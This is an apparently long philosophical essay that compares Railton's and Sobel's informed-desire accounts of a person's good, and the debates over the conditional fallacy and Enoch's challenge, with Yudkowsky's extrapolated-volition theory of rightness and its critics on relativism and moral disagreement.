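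Lonnie is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. He wants to feel better and settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. His trouble is partly homesickness and partly dehydration, which people often can't detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Lonnie-Plus knows all this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even help with the homesickness, and how distasteful Lonnie would find them. So Lonnie-Plus might well want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act as if he did.

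Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie remains listless. Both men did what they wanted, but Railton argues that Tad did better because his wants better reflected his interests. Tad may have known the standard treatment for dehydration, or he may have been lucky. Lonnie would not have been helped by a firm belief that milk was good for him. Railton takes this as a sign that a person's interests are real features of their situation, since they explain how things turn out whatever the person believes about them.

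According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks make it true that he has an interest in clear fluids. Those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to have them, but Lonnie-Plus's wish does not make the fluids good for Lonnie. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose that someone who knew all the relevant physics would give a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physics explains why the expert would give that estimate, which has no effect on the uranium.

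Likewise, if lemonade is good for the friend, it is good because of their thirst, their tastes and the contents of the refrigerator. The imagined friend is a way to specify which facts matter and how they combine, and has no more authority over the actual friend than the expert has over the uranium. This makes the view somewhat less strange. It also brings Railton close to those who say the helper serves the friend's present desires, since they too explain the choice by facts about the friend as they are.

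Lonnie's case does not clearly separate the two positions. He already wants to feel better, so someone who relies only on present desires can say that clear fluids serve that desire and milk does not. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post written after a philosophy class, argues that if Railton gives A+ only information and skill in choosing means, then A+ should have the same final desires as A. In that case we could leave A+ out and say that A's good is whatever would best fulfil A's final desires.

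According to the blogger, Railton said, when asked, that learning a great deal might itself change what a person wants for its own sake. The blogger was not satisfied, and imagined people who would come to want to count blades of grass for its own sake if they learned all the facts about snails. Nothing about snails makes counting grass worthwhile, so the new desire looks like a fault in their psychology rather than a guide to their good. A commenter on the post suggested that if people really were like that, counting grass would be in their interest, but that we have little reason to think we are like that.

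This exchange shows what is in dispute more clearly than the Lonnie case does. Both sides let the helper use any fact about how to satisfy the friend's final desires. They disagree about whether the new final desires the friend would form on learning more also matter. This disagreement makes a difference in the case of the friend who would come to love birch sap after one sip, and in Sobel's pineapple case.

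### Why the idealised self must advise

A simpler theory than Railton's would define a person's good as whatever they would want *for themselves* if they were fully informed. The friend would benefit from being told what is in the refrigerator, but this theory absurdly implies otherwise, because a fully informed friend would already know and so would not want to be told.

Philosophers call this mistake the *conditional fallacy*. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, offered the first clear description of it, and found it in several theories of knowledge as well as in ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good". It threatens any analysis of the form

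P if and only if (if C were the case, Q would be the case),

because bringing about C may interfere with P or Q. In the kitchen, P is "telling the friend what is in the refrigerator would be good for them", C is "the friend knows what is in it" and Q is "the friend wants to be told". P is true only because C is false, and if C were true, Q would be false. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives the example of someone who has a reason to go to the library and look something up. With full information, they would have no motive to go.

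Railton anticipated this difficulty in a footnote, where he observes that A+ presumably wants no more information, because there is none left to get, but might still want A to want it. This is why Railton asks what A+ would want in A's place. A friend who knows about the lemonade can still see that a thirsty person who has not looked in the refrigerator would be better off knowing. On the adviser version, it is therefore good for the friend to be told.

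The change also deals with experiences worth having only once. Robertson reports an example from an earlier paper by Sobel, about a food that tastes so unusual that anyone who has tried it is glad they did but never wants it again. An idealised self who has tried it wouldn't want any more, but would say it is worth a taste for a version of themselves who never has.

Robertson suggests that an adviser may not need full information. Knowing that someone is ignorant about something may be enough to see that they have a reason to go to the library, and an adviser could know of that ignorance while sharing it. The friend already knows they haven't looked in the refrigerator, so no better-informed friend is needed to explain why they would want a report.

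Asking A+ to imagine being A also creates problems. Railton admits that A+ might be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has in his improved state, and compares this to how measuring something can disturb it. The blog post gives a drastic example from someone in the class. Suppose A's strongest desire is never to become stupider, so that A would rather die than decline, and A+ still has this desire. When A+ imagines being in A's condition, which for him would be a catastrophic loss of intelligence, he says that he would want to die in that condition. But A hasn't declined, so dying is plainly not in A's interest.

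The blogger discusses two repairs, both based on suggestions by the philosopher Liz Harman. One is to settle what A's desire is about before idealising A, so that A+ wants only not to be stupider than A actually is. The other is to ask A+ what he wants on the hypothesis that he *is* A and always has been, rather than what he would want if he were to *become* like A. A reader objected that A+ would then have to use his knowledge while supposing he lacks it. The blogger replied that this is possible if A+ reasons from the facts and ignores that he knows them. An informed friend can do this fairly easily: "There is lemonade in the refrigerator. Supposing I had no idea of that, I'd want somebody to tell me."

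Some philosophers replace the imagined adviser with one who talks to the person. Kate Manne holds that a person has a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation with a wise, well-informed adviser would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, tests this account on the case of Mr. Thirsty, who holds a glass of petrol and thinks it is gin. Mr. Thirsty surely has a reason to find out what is in the glass. But by the end of a full conversation the adviser will have told him, so he will no longer be motivated to find out. Manne's remedy is to stop the conversation early, when the adviser has said only that the glass doesn't contain what Mr. Thirsty thinks it does, and Mr. Thirsty has said he would like to know more.

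Hyun accepts that answer for Mr. Thirsty but describes two people for whom it does not work. Ms. Introvert is lonely and has a very good reason to call an old friend who is in town, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to the adviser she would not want to call anybody. Mrs. Prideful is hungry and has a reason to eat a snack, but she loses all her ordinary motives whenever she meets someone far more rational than she is. Neither case is a direct counterexample to Railton's account, because A+ never meets A. Together with the case about mental decline, the two cases suggest that this kind of account is open to counterexamples as long as the imagined situation can disturb the person whose good is in question.

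Another objection is that advice may not move the person who receives it. Michael Smith argued for an "advice model" of reasons, on which we have reason to do what our rational selves would advise us to do. In *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, Johnson (1997) defended the older "example model", on which we have reason to do what we would be motivated to do if we were rational. He argued that the example model can accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that a theory based on advice no longer ties reasons to motivation as Smith intended. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert replied that reasons remain tied to motivation because the adviser's recommendations depend so heavily on the actual person's psychology.

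The adviser version solves the problem about being told what is in the refrigerator, and the repairs to it are plausible. But it changes what the helper is trying to work out. Yudkowsky's helper predicts what the friend would choose after looking on the shelf, whereas Railton's theory concerns what a wiser version of the friend would want the friend to seek. These can differ. Someone with a sweet tooth who also cares about their teeth might choose lemonade every time and still advise themselves to have water. Lonnie might still crave milk after learning about dehydration, since, as Railton says, being convinced that a desire is mistaken doesn't always remove it. A helper who brings Lonnie clear fluids may therefore be doing what is good for him but not what he would ask for if he knew everything.

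### Goods that do not depend on wanting

On all these theories, what is good for people depends in some way on what they want or would want, but on *objective theories* of a person's good it does not. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the name "objective list theory" to the view that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. His examples of possible goods include knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and his examples of possible evils include deception and the loss of liberty or dignity.

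One objection to the informed-wish view is that some people might be fully informed and still want very little. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that this would be the man's good. Many people find that hard to believe and think the man is missing something, even if no amount of information would make him want it.

Williams considers a similar case, in which a person needs medicine but has no interest in taking it. He allows that this indifference need not rest on a false belief and could survive careful deliberation. In that case, he says, the person has no reason to take the medicine, at least in the sense of "reason" that depends on a person's motives. He adds that we are seldom sure that someone is like this, because we usually suspect that at some level they must want to be well.

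Williams is more doubtful about reasons unconnected to anyone's motives. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that if the family's claim means anything, it must mean that Owen would come to want to join if he deliberated rationally. But Owen has no motive from which such deliberation could begin. Williams thinks it very plausible that all claims of this kind are false.

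This argument is about reasons for action, and it leaves room for an objective theory of a person's good. Someone could say that medicine is good for the indifferent patient even though the patient has no reason, in Williams's sense, to take it. Railton accepts that people might be made so that they need "some not-very-appetizing things" to flourish, and he would rather call those things ugly or immoral than deny that they are good for anyone.

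An objective theory can explain part of what the helper does for the friend. Fluids are good for a thirsty body, and enjoyment plausibly belongs on any list of goods, so lemonade is better than nothing. To explain why lemonade is better for this friend than ginger beer, the theory has to take the friend's tastes into account. The theory also leaves open that water would be best for the friend even if the friend, knowing everything, would still prefer lemonade. That wouldn't settle whether the helper should bring water, and an objective theorist who counts liberty as a good has some reason to say the helper shouldn't.

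### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

David Enoch argues in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people who appeal to informed wishes can justify doing so only if they accept that value is independent of what anyone wants. He compares an informed wish to the reading of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. But if the reading *made* it a certain time, Enoch says in a passage Sobel quotes, you would have no such reason to improve the watch, since whatever it showed would be correct. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's desires with information if the desires are meant to detect what is good for them. If the desires are supposed to make things good for them, Enoch asks, why not use the desires they already have?

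Enoch considers other answers his opponents might give. One is that informed desires give more believable results than actual ones. He replies that a theory also needs some rationale apart from giving the right results, or else the idealisation is ad hoc. Another answer is that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully before deciding. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this practice is that we believe, perhaps without noticing, in values that exist independently of us, and are trying to see them better. He allows that his opponents could escape his objection by admitting that informed desires replace our ordinary idea of value rather than analyse it. Sobel remarks that Enoch concedes a lot here, because many leading defenders of informed desires, including Railton and Brandt, had presented their theories in that spirit.

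Sobel agrees that information is valuable because it helps a person see certain facts more clearly, but he says these are facts about what the options are like and need not be facts about value. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers might vary the order of the samples, have the taster cleanse their palate between them and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. These steps improve the result by giving the taster a more accurate impression of each flavour. The testers can take them without any idea which flavour will win, and without assuming that one is best independently of whether anyone likes it.

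Sobel also argues that a desire based on a false picture is not really for the thing itself. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. If a person's good depends on what they want, it is natural to give more weight to desires based on an accurate picture of their objects. Sobel doubts that anyone adopted the full-information theory to secure results they had already decided on. The theory would serve that purpose poorly, because it is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

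Enoch's case depends on the claim that a desire-based theory should start from actual desires, because only they connect a person's good with the person as they are. Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would like if they knew more about it. Parents tell children to try something because they might like it, and visitors ask locals which restaurants are good. Someone who refused to ask, for fear of acquiring desires that were not truly their own, would be very odd.

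Sobel also discusses the philosopher Donald Hubin, who counts only actual final desires. On Hubin's view, if people are disappointed when they get what they thought they wanted, this is a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch's challenge applies to this view too. He asks why some desires should count and others not, and says that a theory which counts only final desires needs a justification as much as one that idealises. So people who explain the choice of lemonade by the friend's present thirst also need a justification, since they too set aside something the friend actually wants, namely the juice in the refrigerator.

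Enoch rejected Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey has since argued that both critics and defenders overlook the very different roles idealisation can play in a desire-based theory.

Sobel's reply seems to answer the charge that idealising is pointless without independent values, because the ice cream test has a clear point and does not depend on them. It is less clear why a desire that fits its object should determine what is good for someone, and a person who did not already accept a desire-based theory would have little reason to agree that it does. The reply also applies less well to the orange juice case. Sobel wants information to help people who lack an accurate idea of what something is like. A friend who has never tasted birch sap is in that position, but the friend who asked for orange juice already knows what lemonade tastes like.

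## Extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right

Railton, Sobel and Enoch argue about what is good *for* a person, whereas Yudkowsky's theory is about what is right. In the Arbital essay, he claims that anyone who asks what is right, and means something by it, is asking about the output of a "logical function". A function here is a rule that turns an input into an output, as addition turns two numbers into their sum. The function for "right" would take a possible state of the world and return a verdict on it. We would arrive at this function by extrapolating our present way of deciding.

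Yudkowsky claims that when a person says "right", the word refers to whatever would result from extrapolating that person's mind as it is at that moment. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so nobody knows its full result, and our moral opinions are guesses about it.

### What goes into the function

The lemonade case illustrates added knowledge, one of Yudkowsky's three directions of extrapolation. The second is hearing and assessing more arguments. He imagines someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is reflectivity. He imagines someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes their motive is pure goodness of heart. If they could read a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind.

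Arguments and self-knowledge are harder to handle than facts about a refrigerator. Some things change a person's mind without giving them a reason, such as Yudkowsky's example of a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks a viewer's brain. The function therefore has to include the person's own standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely alters opinions. Greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, and Yudkowsky leaves it open.

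Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, an earlier and longer statement of the theory, starts with an imaginary machine built to save a child from a train. The machine works backwards from situations in which the child lives. If flipping a switch stops the train, the machine labels that event "leads to the child living". It then gives the same label to pulling the string that flips the switch and to pressing the button that pulls the string. If the machine had a word "should", the word would stand for that label. A person's "should" works similarly but stands for a far longer function, which people use all day without being able to write down. The function begins with whether everyone survived, how many people are happy and whether they control their own lives. It also includes the arguments that would change our answers if we heard them.

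### The convictions the theory is meant to save

Yudkowsky wants to keep several things that most people believe about morality before they have studied any philosophy:

- A person can think something right and be mistaken. An uneven division of a pie may be unfair even if none of the people eating it has noticed.
- People can learn about right and wrong, and change their minds for the better.
- Taking a pill that changes what you think is right does not change what is right.
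- Life, health, happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom and the other items on a well-known list by the philosopher William Frankena are at least mostly good.

The last conviction allows that we may be wrong about some of Frankena's list, but we know enough to be sure that the number of paperclips in existence is not the only good thing. *The Meaning of Right* makes the same point against people who say they know nothing about morality, as Yudkowsky once did. Such people still refuse to accept that morality consists in doing whatever Emperor Ming says, and in refusing they rely on some knowledge of what morality is.

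One traditional explanation for these convictions is that rightness is a basic property that science does not describe and that we perceive imperfectly. Yudkowsky compares this property to an XML tag, a label that programmers attach to pieces of text. He objects that there are no such tags, that our brains could not detect them, and that nobody has explained how humans would have evolved to care about them. He adds that even if the tags existed, we would have no obvious reason to care about them, and swapping them should not make murder good.

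In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky develops the point about swapping tags into an argument. Atheists often say that morality can't come from God's commands, because slaughtering babies would not become good if God ordered it. Yudkowsky adds that rewriting a great stone tablet of morality, or changing any other physical thing, would not make it good either. He concludes that rightness must be a matter of logic, since only logical truths stay the same however the world is rearranged.

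This conclusion is hasty. Philosophers who believe in irreducible moral properties usually think that an act's rightness depends on its ordinary features, so nobody could change its rightness without changing those features. They can also say that basic moral truths hold in every possible world, so on their view too, rewriting the tablet would change nothing. These philosophers have more trouble answering Yudkowsky's objections about how we could perceive such properties and why we would care about them.

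### Six apples

Yudkowsky begins his own proposal with an example of six apples on a table. There are six because the function "count the apples on the table" gives 6 when we apply it to that table, even though no apple is labelled "6" and grinding up the table would not produce a particle of sixness.

If there are six apples on a table, their number has many of the properties we expect rightness to have. People can miscount the apples and correct themselves by counting again. There are still six when nobody is looking, and a pill that made you see seven would not change that. Someone who is bad at arithmetic and baffled by the nature of numbers can still be certain that the number of apples is not a paperclip. If human history had gone differently, our brains might have computed something other than a count when we looked at the table, but there would still have been six apples. Yudkowsky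 suggests that rightness is the output of a similar but much more complicated function.

But people know how to count, whereas they can't state the function for "right". *The Meaning of Right* gives a second example that is closer in this respect, about people whose brains automatically divide any group of objects by five and register the remainder. To them, a group of 17 would look the same as a group of 2 in this one way. They might have a word for that look without knowing that it had anything to do with division. They would be wrong to think of it as an extra physical attribute, like electric charge, but they would still be right that a group of 17 has it and a group of 18 doesn't.

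Yudkowsky also uses an example about counting to explain how you could learn about something outside your mind from facts about your mind. Suppose a superintelligent AI tells you how many grains of sand you would think were on a beach if your brain could take in everything the AI knew. You would learn the number of grains, although your brain has no influence on it. In the same way, he says, if a trustworthy AI told you that after enough thought you would not want to eat cows, you would have real information about whether it is right to eat them.

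The apple example shows that a property can be objective without being a physical ingredient of anything, which fairly answers those who think morality must be an illusion if science finds no trace of it. But we can check a method of counting independently of the person who uses it. If I say there are seven apples when there are only six, we can try to give one to each of seven people and see that somebody goes without. Yudkowsky offers no similar check on a person's function for "right", because that function is what "right" means when the person uses the word.

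### How the theory deals with the pill

A theory that ties rightness to a person's mind might seem to imply that changing the mind changes what is right. To see how Yudkowsky avoids this, write F(m) for the function that would result from extrapolating a mind m. Let a be your actual mind now, and let k be the mind you would have after taking a pill that made you want to kill people. Then

"right", as you use it now, refers to F(a).

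When you ask whether it would be right to kill people after taking the pill, you are asking whether those killings would be right under F(a). They would be wrong under F(a), and although they might be right under F(k), you did not ask about F(k). So on this theory, you would be correct to say that even if you wanted to kill people, that would not make it right.

*The Meaning of Right* uses the programming distinction between two-place and one-place functions. A two-place function for "sexy" takes two inputs, an admirer and the person admired. A one-place function takes only the person admired, because one particular admirer's taste is already built in. Yudkowsky treats "right" as a one-place function, so what is right in an imagined situation doesn't depend on the mind you would have there.

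Toby Ord, a moral philosopher, summarized the theory this way: "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) by comparing two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, one calculates 2 + 3. The other calculates what it will display, so it can display anything and be correct. A person for whom "right" meant "whatever I will decide" would be like the second calculator, and Yudkowsky says that we are like the first. We ask what will keep our friends from getting hurt and how we can all have more fun, among a thousand other things, and our answers can be wrong.

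This can be reconciled with the Arbital essay, which defines "right" by what a mind would conclude after extrapolation. The two are consistent if extrapolating the mind identifies which question "right" stands for, and that question is about people getting hurt rather than about the mind. Several philosophers have compared this to rigid designation, where a word keeps the same reference even when we use it to talk about other possible situations. Yudkowsky disagrees in *By Which It May Be Judged*, because he cares about fairness itself and not about the word "fair". The comparison still seems apt, since his answer to the pill depends on keeping the reference of "right" fixed to the actual mind.

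It protects only a person who has not yet taken the pill. Suppose somebody slipped it into your tea last night. Your actual mind this morning is k, so "right" as you use it now refers to F(k). Yudkowsky can reply that F(k) might still condemn killing, because on learning about the tea you would probably regard the drug as an illegitimate influence and disown the desires it gave you. But this reply works only if the pill didn't change your standards for what counts as a good reason, and a more thorough pill would change those too.

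Ord asked a related question in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. If someone's preferences change, did they mean something different by "should" before and after, or were they wrong at one of those times? Yudkowsky answered that it depends on what caused the change. If they learned a fact, or changed their mind in another way that their earlier outlook allows for, they have made moral progress and still mean the same thing by "should". If an unwelcome force such as a hostile AI reprograms their brain, it harms them, and something other than "should" directs their actions from then on.

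Ord then asked about Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky said that her starting point includes her openness to those arguments as well as her present concern, so what she should do depends on everyone's pleasure, though she doesn't yet know it. Ord also asked about a series of changes in which each version of a person approves of the next, but the first would be appalled by the last. Yudkowsky was content to call that progress, and said the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation.

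### The theory among its neighbours

Yudkowsky calls the theory *cognitivist*, because moral statements can be true or false. He also calls it *naturalist*, because rightness is not an irreducible property outside the natural world, and *reductionist*, because a powerful enough computer could in principle work out what is right.

Yudkowsky also describes the theory as more "synthetic" than "analytic", which is questionable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, synthetic naturalists deny that claims connecting the moral with the natural are analytic, meaning true because of what the words mean. He uses the label because we don't have enough self-knowledge or computing power to discover what is right by thinking about the word. That is a reason to doubt that we can know which acts are right just by understanding "right". But he says that the connection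 between "right" and extrapolation *is* analytic, so by the usual definition he looks like an analytic naturalist.

He lists the ideal adviser theories of Harsanyi and Railton among the theory's closest relatives, along with reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they agree. He also names the philosopher Frank Jackson's moral functionalism. In *Moral Functionalism* (2023), Jackson and Pettit explain that they took the idea from the theory that words such as "pain" get their meanings from their place in our everyday understanding of minds. In their view, moral words similarly get their meanings from their place in "folk morality", or everyday moral opinion. An act is right if and only if it has the property that fills the role folk morality gives to "right".

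Jackson means a *mature* folk morality, an improved version of what people now believe. He thinks we can know just from the meaning of "right" that it refers to whatever property fills the role this morality gives it, but we must investigate to find out which property that is. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction, and both allow that present moral opinion may be mistaken. But Yudkowsky starts from one person's mind rather than from shared moral opinions, as Jackson does.

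The philosopher David Lewis proposed in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. As he points out, this raises the questions of what the ideal conditions are and who "we" are. Yudkowsky answers the first question with his three directions of extrapolation. He answers the second by applying the theory to each person separately, and most objections from critics arise from this answer.

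### The paperclip maximiser and two kinds of internalism

Yudkowsky admits that his theory conflicts with the common conviction that a valid moral argument ought to persuade anyone who is not making a mistake. His example is a paperclip maximiser nicknamed Clippy, an imaginary agent that is highly intelligent and does only what leads to the most paperclips. If you explain to Clippy that killing everybody would be unjust, it will carry on, even if it understands you and reasons well. According to Yudkowsky, Clippy chooses its actions by a different function from yours, so it does not even disagree with you about what is right.

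Yudkowsky gives up the conviction and calls his theory *externalist*, because he rejects two ways of keeping it. The first is to conclude that there are no valid moral arguments, since none would move Clippy. He finds this pointless, because that conclusion would not move Clippy either. The second is to insist that any truly reasonable mind would see that paperclips don't matter. He regards this as a word game, and a dangerous one if it leads AI developers to expect that intelligent systems will automatically behave decently.

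He calls the conviction "moral internalism", which is likely to confuse readers of other philosophers, who usually use the term for a connection between a person's own moral judgements and their motives. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith describes it as a necessary connection between judging it right to do something and having some motive to do it, though perhaps not the strongest one. Smith asked how this could be true if moral judgements are beliefs and motives require desires, because a belief doesn't seem to guarantee a desire.

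Clippy's indifference to moral arguments is compatible with internalism in this usual sense, since Clippy may make no moral judgements for a motive to accompany. A problem arises only if Clippy works out what humans mean by "wrong", correctly classifies killing as wrong, and still doesn't care. An internalist would then have to deny that Clippy had really made a moral judgement.

It is not obvious whether, on Yudkowsky's theory, someone who judges an act right must be motivated to do it. If I judge that I ought to visit a sick aunt, then on his theory I have a belief about what an extrapolation of my mind would favour, and I could have that belief while feeling no inclination to go. The first comment under *The Meaning of Right* raises a similar difficulty about which arguments matter. If they are the ones that would move us to act, then morality is what we would want after thinking everything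 through. If they are the ones that would only get us to agree that an act is "moral", we still need to know what we would be agreeing to.

### Moore's open question

More than a century ago, the British philosopher G. E. Moore devised a test for definitions of goodness. If "good" means "pleasant", then asking whether pleasant things are good should be as trivial as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But the first question seems to be a real one, so the definition must be wrong. The same test applies to Yudkowsky's theory, because we can understand it perfectly well and still wonder whether what we would want after extrapolation is good.

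In the Arbital essay, Yudkowsky replies that the identity between rightness and extrapolated volition was never supposed to be obvious. People start out feeling that some acts are right, without a theory of what "right" refers to. Working out the best account of those feelings takes long thought, so we should expect the question to seem open at first.

In *The Meaning of Right* he also says that "Why is happiness good?" resembles "Why does 4 = 4?" more than "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?" If we replace "good" with what it stands for, we are asking why happiness is on a list that includes happiness, survival, justice and so on. *By Which It May Be Judged* explains that the question would seem open even if someone wrote out the whole function, because we can't read our own brains' code and so wouldn't recognise the function as a description of what we care about.

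The reply blocks Moore's inference. Many people who understand the words would still have to stop and think about whether the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, as 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, but a short proof removes the doubt. Yudkowsky has no such proof of his identity, so the question may seem open because we have not thought for long enough or because the theory is false. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* reports general agreement that Moore's argument does not refute every kind of moral naturalism, but notes that many philosophers still think it works against the analytic kind, which on the usual definition includes Yudkowsky's theory.

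His remark about happiness also assumes that you and I have the same list. *The Meaning of Right* ends by claiming that Yudkowsky's phrase "that big function" and your word "right" refer to the same computation. A commenter replied that your word refers to *your* function, which may differ from his.

### Whether people who disagree are talking past each other

The philosopher Richard Chappell turned this into an objection, to which Yudkowsky responded in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008). If Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they plainly disagree. But Chappell argued that, on Yudkowsky's theory, Bob is saying only that *his* function prohibits abortion, and Sally could accept that while still saying that hers permits it. They would then not be disagreeing, just as two people on the phone in different cities don't disagree when one says "It's raining here"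 and the other says "It's dry here".

Yudkowsky first replies that Sally need not accept it, because Bob can be wrong about his own function. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel. He may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. His religious upbringing may still affect his judgement, although he now rejects that influence. Or he may believe that right and wrong depend on God's word, a belief he would give up if he knew more. In each case Bob's opinion about abortion differs from what he would conclude after extrapolation, and Sally can tell him so.

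But people who argue about abortion are not usually trying to correct each other's self-knowledge, and Yudkowsky agrees that it would be unrealistic to describe the dispute that way. He thinks that Bob and Sally each expect most humans to adopt their view after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. They assume that their functions are alike, at least on this issue, so they treat "Is abortion wrong?" as a single question that one of them has answered incorrectly. If their functions differ on this issue, both were mistaken in thinking that they disagreed.

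In the comments, Chappell explained that he had meant to stipulate that Bob was not mistaken about his own commitments. Even then, he said, Bob and Sally could truly disagree, and denying this was a significant drawback of the theory. He thought it part of the concept of morality that its standards are common to all fully reasonable agents. Yudkowsky rejects this claim because of Clippy.

Chappell also imagined that Bob is incurably illogical, so that no fact or argument would shift him. We want to say that Bob is wrong, but a theory based on what Bob would believe after hearing more arguments may not let us. The Arbital essay, written some years later, partly answers this by extrapolating a person's ability to assess arguments as well as the number they hear. The extrapolated Bob would therefore be more logical than the real one. But the standards for a valid argument still come from Bob,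 and if they are faulty, extrapolation may preserve the fault.

Other readers called the theory relativism. One of them, Allan Crossman, accepted that there are objective facts about what any given function approves of, but saw no way to show that one person's function is more correct than another's. In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Allan labelled Yudkowsky's morality Morality_8472 and asked why we should choose it over Morality_11283. Yudkowsky pointed out that the question contains the word "should", and asked what that word means if it doesn't refer to Morality_8472 or some other particular morality.

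This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a reason that does not depend on any moral standard, but a weaker one to someone who wants a standard they share with the person they are arguing with. A reader of the Arbital essay also objected that if a pill changed your values, what is right would change too. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that this confuses F(a) with F(k), but his answer only explains what "right" refers to when *you* use it. The worry about relativism is that someone else may use it to refer to something different.

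Yudkowsky discusses this using the example of three people who find a pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should each get a third, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take everyone's idea of fairness into account. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. He argues that defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair would be circular. When people disagree about fairness in more complicated cases, they may have reasoned badly from a shared idea of it or have false beliefs about the situation. They may also be using the word "fair" for different things, in which case he thinks they don't disagree about fairness and just want different things.

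The importance of the objection depends on how often people would still disagree after extrapolation. If nearly all of us would agree, Yudkowsky can account for nearly all moral arguments, and the exceptions are tolerable. If not, many people are mistaken when they think they disagree about right and wrong. Jackson's functionalism is less vulnerable to this problem because it starts from a morality that speakers share, although he has to hope that this morality would mature in the same direction for everyone.

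### Fred's wish to kill Steve

The theory also needs some connection between what a person wants and what is right, which the orange juice case does not provide. In that case, the helper extrapolates the *friend's* mind to find out what the friend wants. But according to the theory, when you ask whether it is right to bring the lemonade, your own mind determines what you mean by "right". The friend's informed preference is one of the facts your function takes as input. It usually counts in favour of the lemonade, because most people care whether their friends get what they want, but other facts can outweigh it.

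In 2004, Yudkowsky had already separated helping someone from acting ethically. In his example, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky asks only whether murdering Steve on Fred's behalf would count as helping Fred, and answers that it would not. He says he would refuse to do it in any case, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics.

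In a second version, Fred has decided to kill Steve, he says because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding that Fred simply hates Steve and invented this reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He suspects that if people could routinely edit their own minds, we would think of Fred's later horror much as we think of his regret at choosing the box without the diamond.

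Each version of Fred has better values that conflict with his wish to kill, so what he would want after extrapolation matches what most of us think is right. The two would differ for another Fred who had no such values and would still want Steve dead however much he learned and reflected. Killing Steve would serve this Fred's volition, but it would still be wrong for you to do it. Yudkowsky's parenthesis about his own ethics allows for this, and so does his later theory, because the killing is wrong by your function, regardless of Fred's. So even with a drink, correctly predicting what someone would want is never enough to show that providing it is right.

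Even a perfectly decent person's volition includes much that has nothing to do with morality, such as a preference for lemonade over ginger beer. Yet Yudkowsky defines "right" by extrapolating our whole way of deciding, which includes our tastes and our concern for ourselves. Another commenter on *The Meaning of Right* wants a separate word for those of our values that concern other people and that we expect others to share. The commenter acknowledges that this part of our values is what most people mean by "morality". It does not always determine what we decide to do.

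The unreformable Fred also brings back the problem about disagreement. On Yudkowsky's theory, you speak truly when you say that killing Steve is wrong, but Fred seems to speak truly too when he says that it is right, since his word refers to his own function. A reader made much the same objection about a psychopath who enjoys killing. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky replies that we should be very slow to believe that a human being is like this. He thinks even a psychopath shares our moral outlook if, fully informed, they would take a pill that made them care about other people, and he says he would take such a pill himself if he needed it. He concedes that some psychopaths might refuse. We could still truly say that such a person was doing wrong, and stop them, but we could not say that they had misunderstood what they meant by "right".

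## From correcting one belief to extrapolating a whole person

The decision to bring lemonade depends on what one person would want after looking in the refrigerator, while Yudkowsky's answers about Bob, Sally and the psychopath depend on what people would want after hearing many arguments and coming to understand themselves. The orange juice case gives the larger theory some support if a large extrapolation is just a long series of small ones, but much less if something other than belief has to change along the way.

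### What changes besides belief

The helper changes one belief in the imagined friend and leaves the friend's thirst and tastes alone. Arbital's other examples, the revenge on the Capulets and the campaign against green shoes, are harder to classify. If the avenger wants the Capulets dead because he thinks the city will then be safer, a long talk about feuds can correct that belief, just as a look at the shelf corrects the friend's belief that asking for juice will relieve their thirst. But if he wants the Capulets to suffer because they killed his brother, and doesn't care about the city, a talk that changes his mind has changed something he wanted for its own sake.

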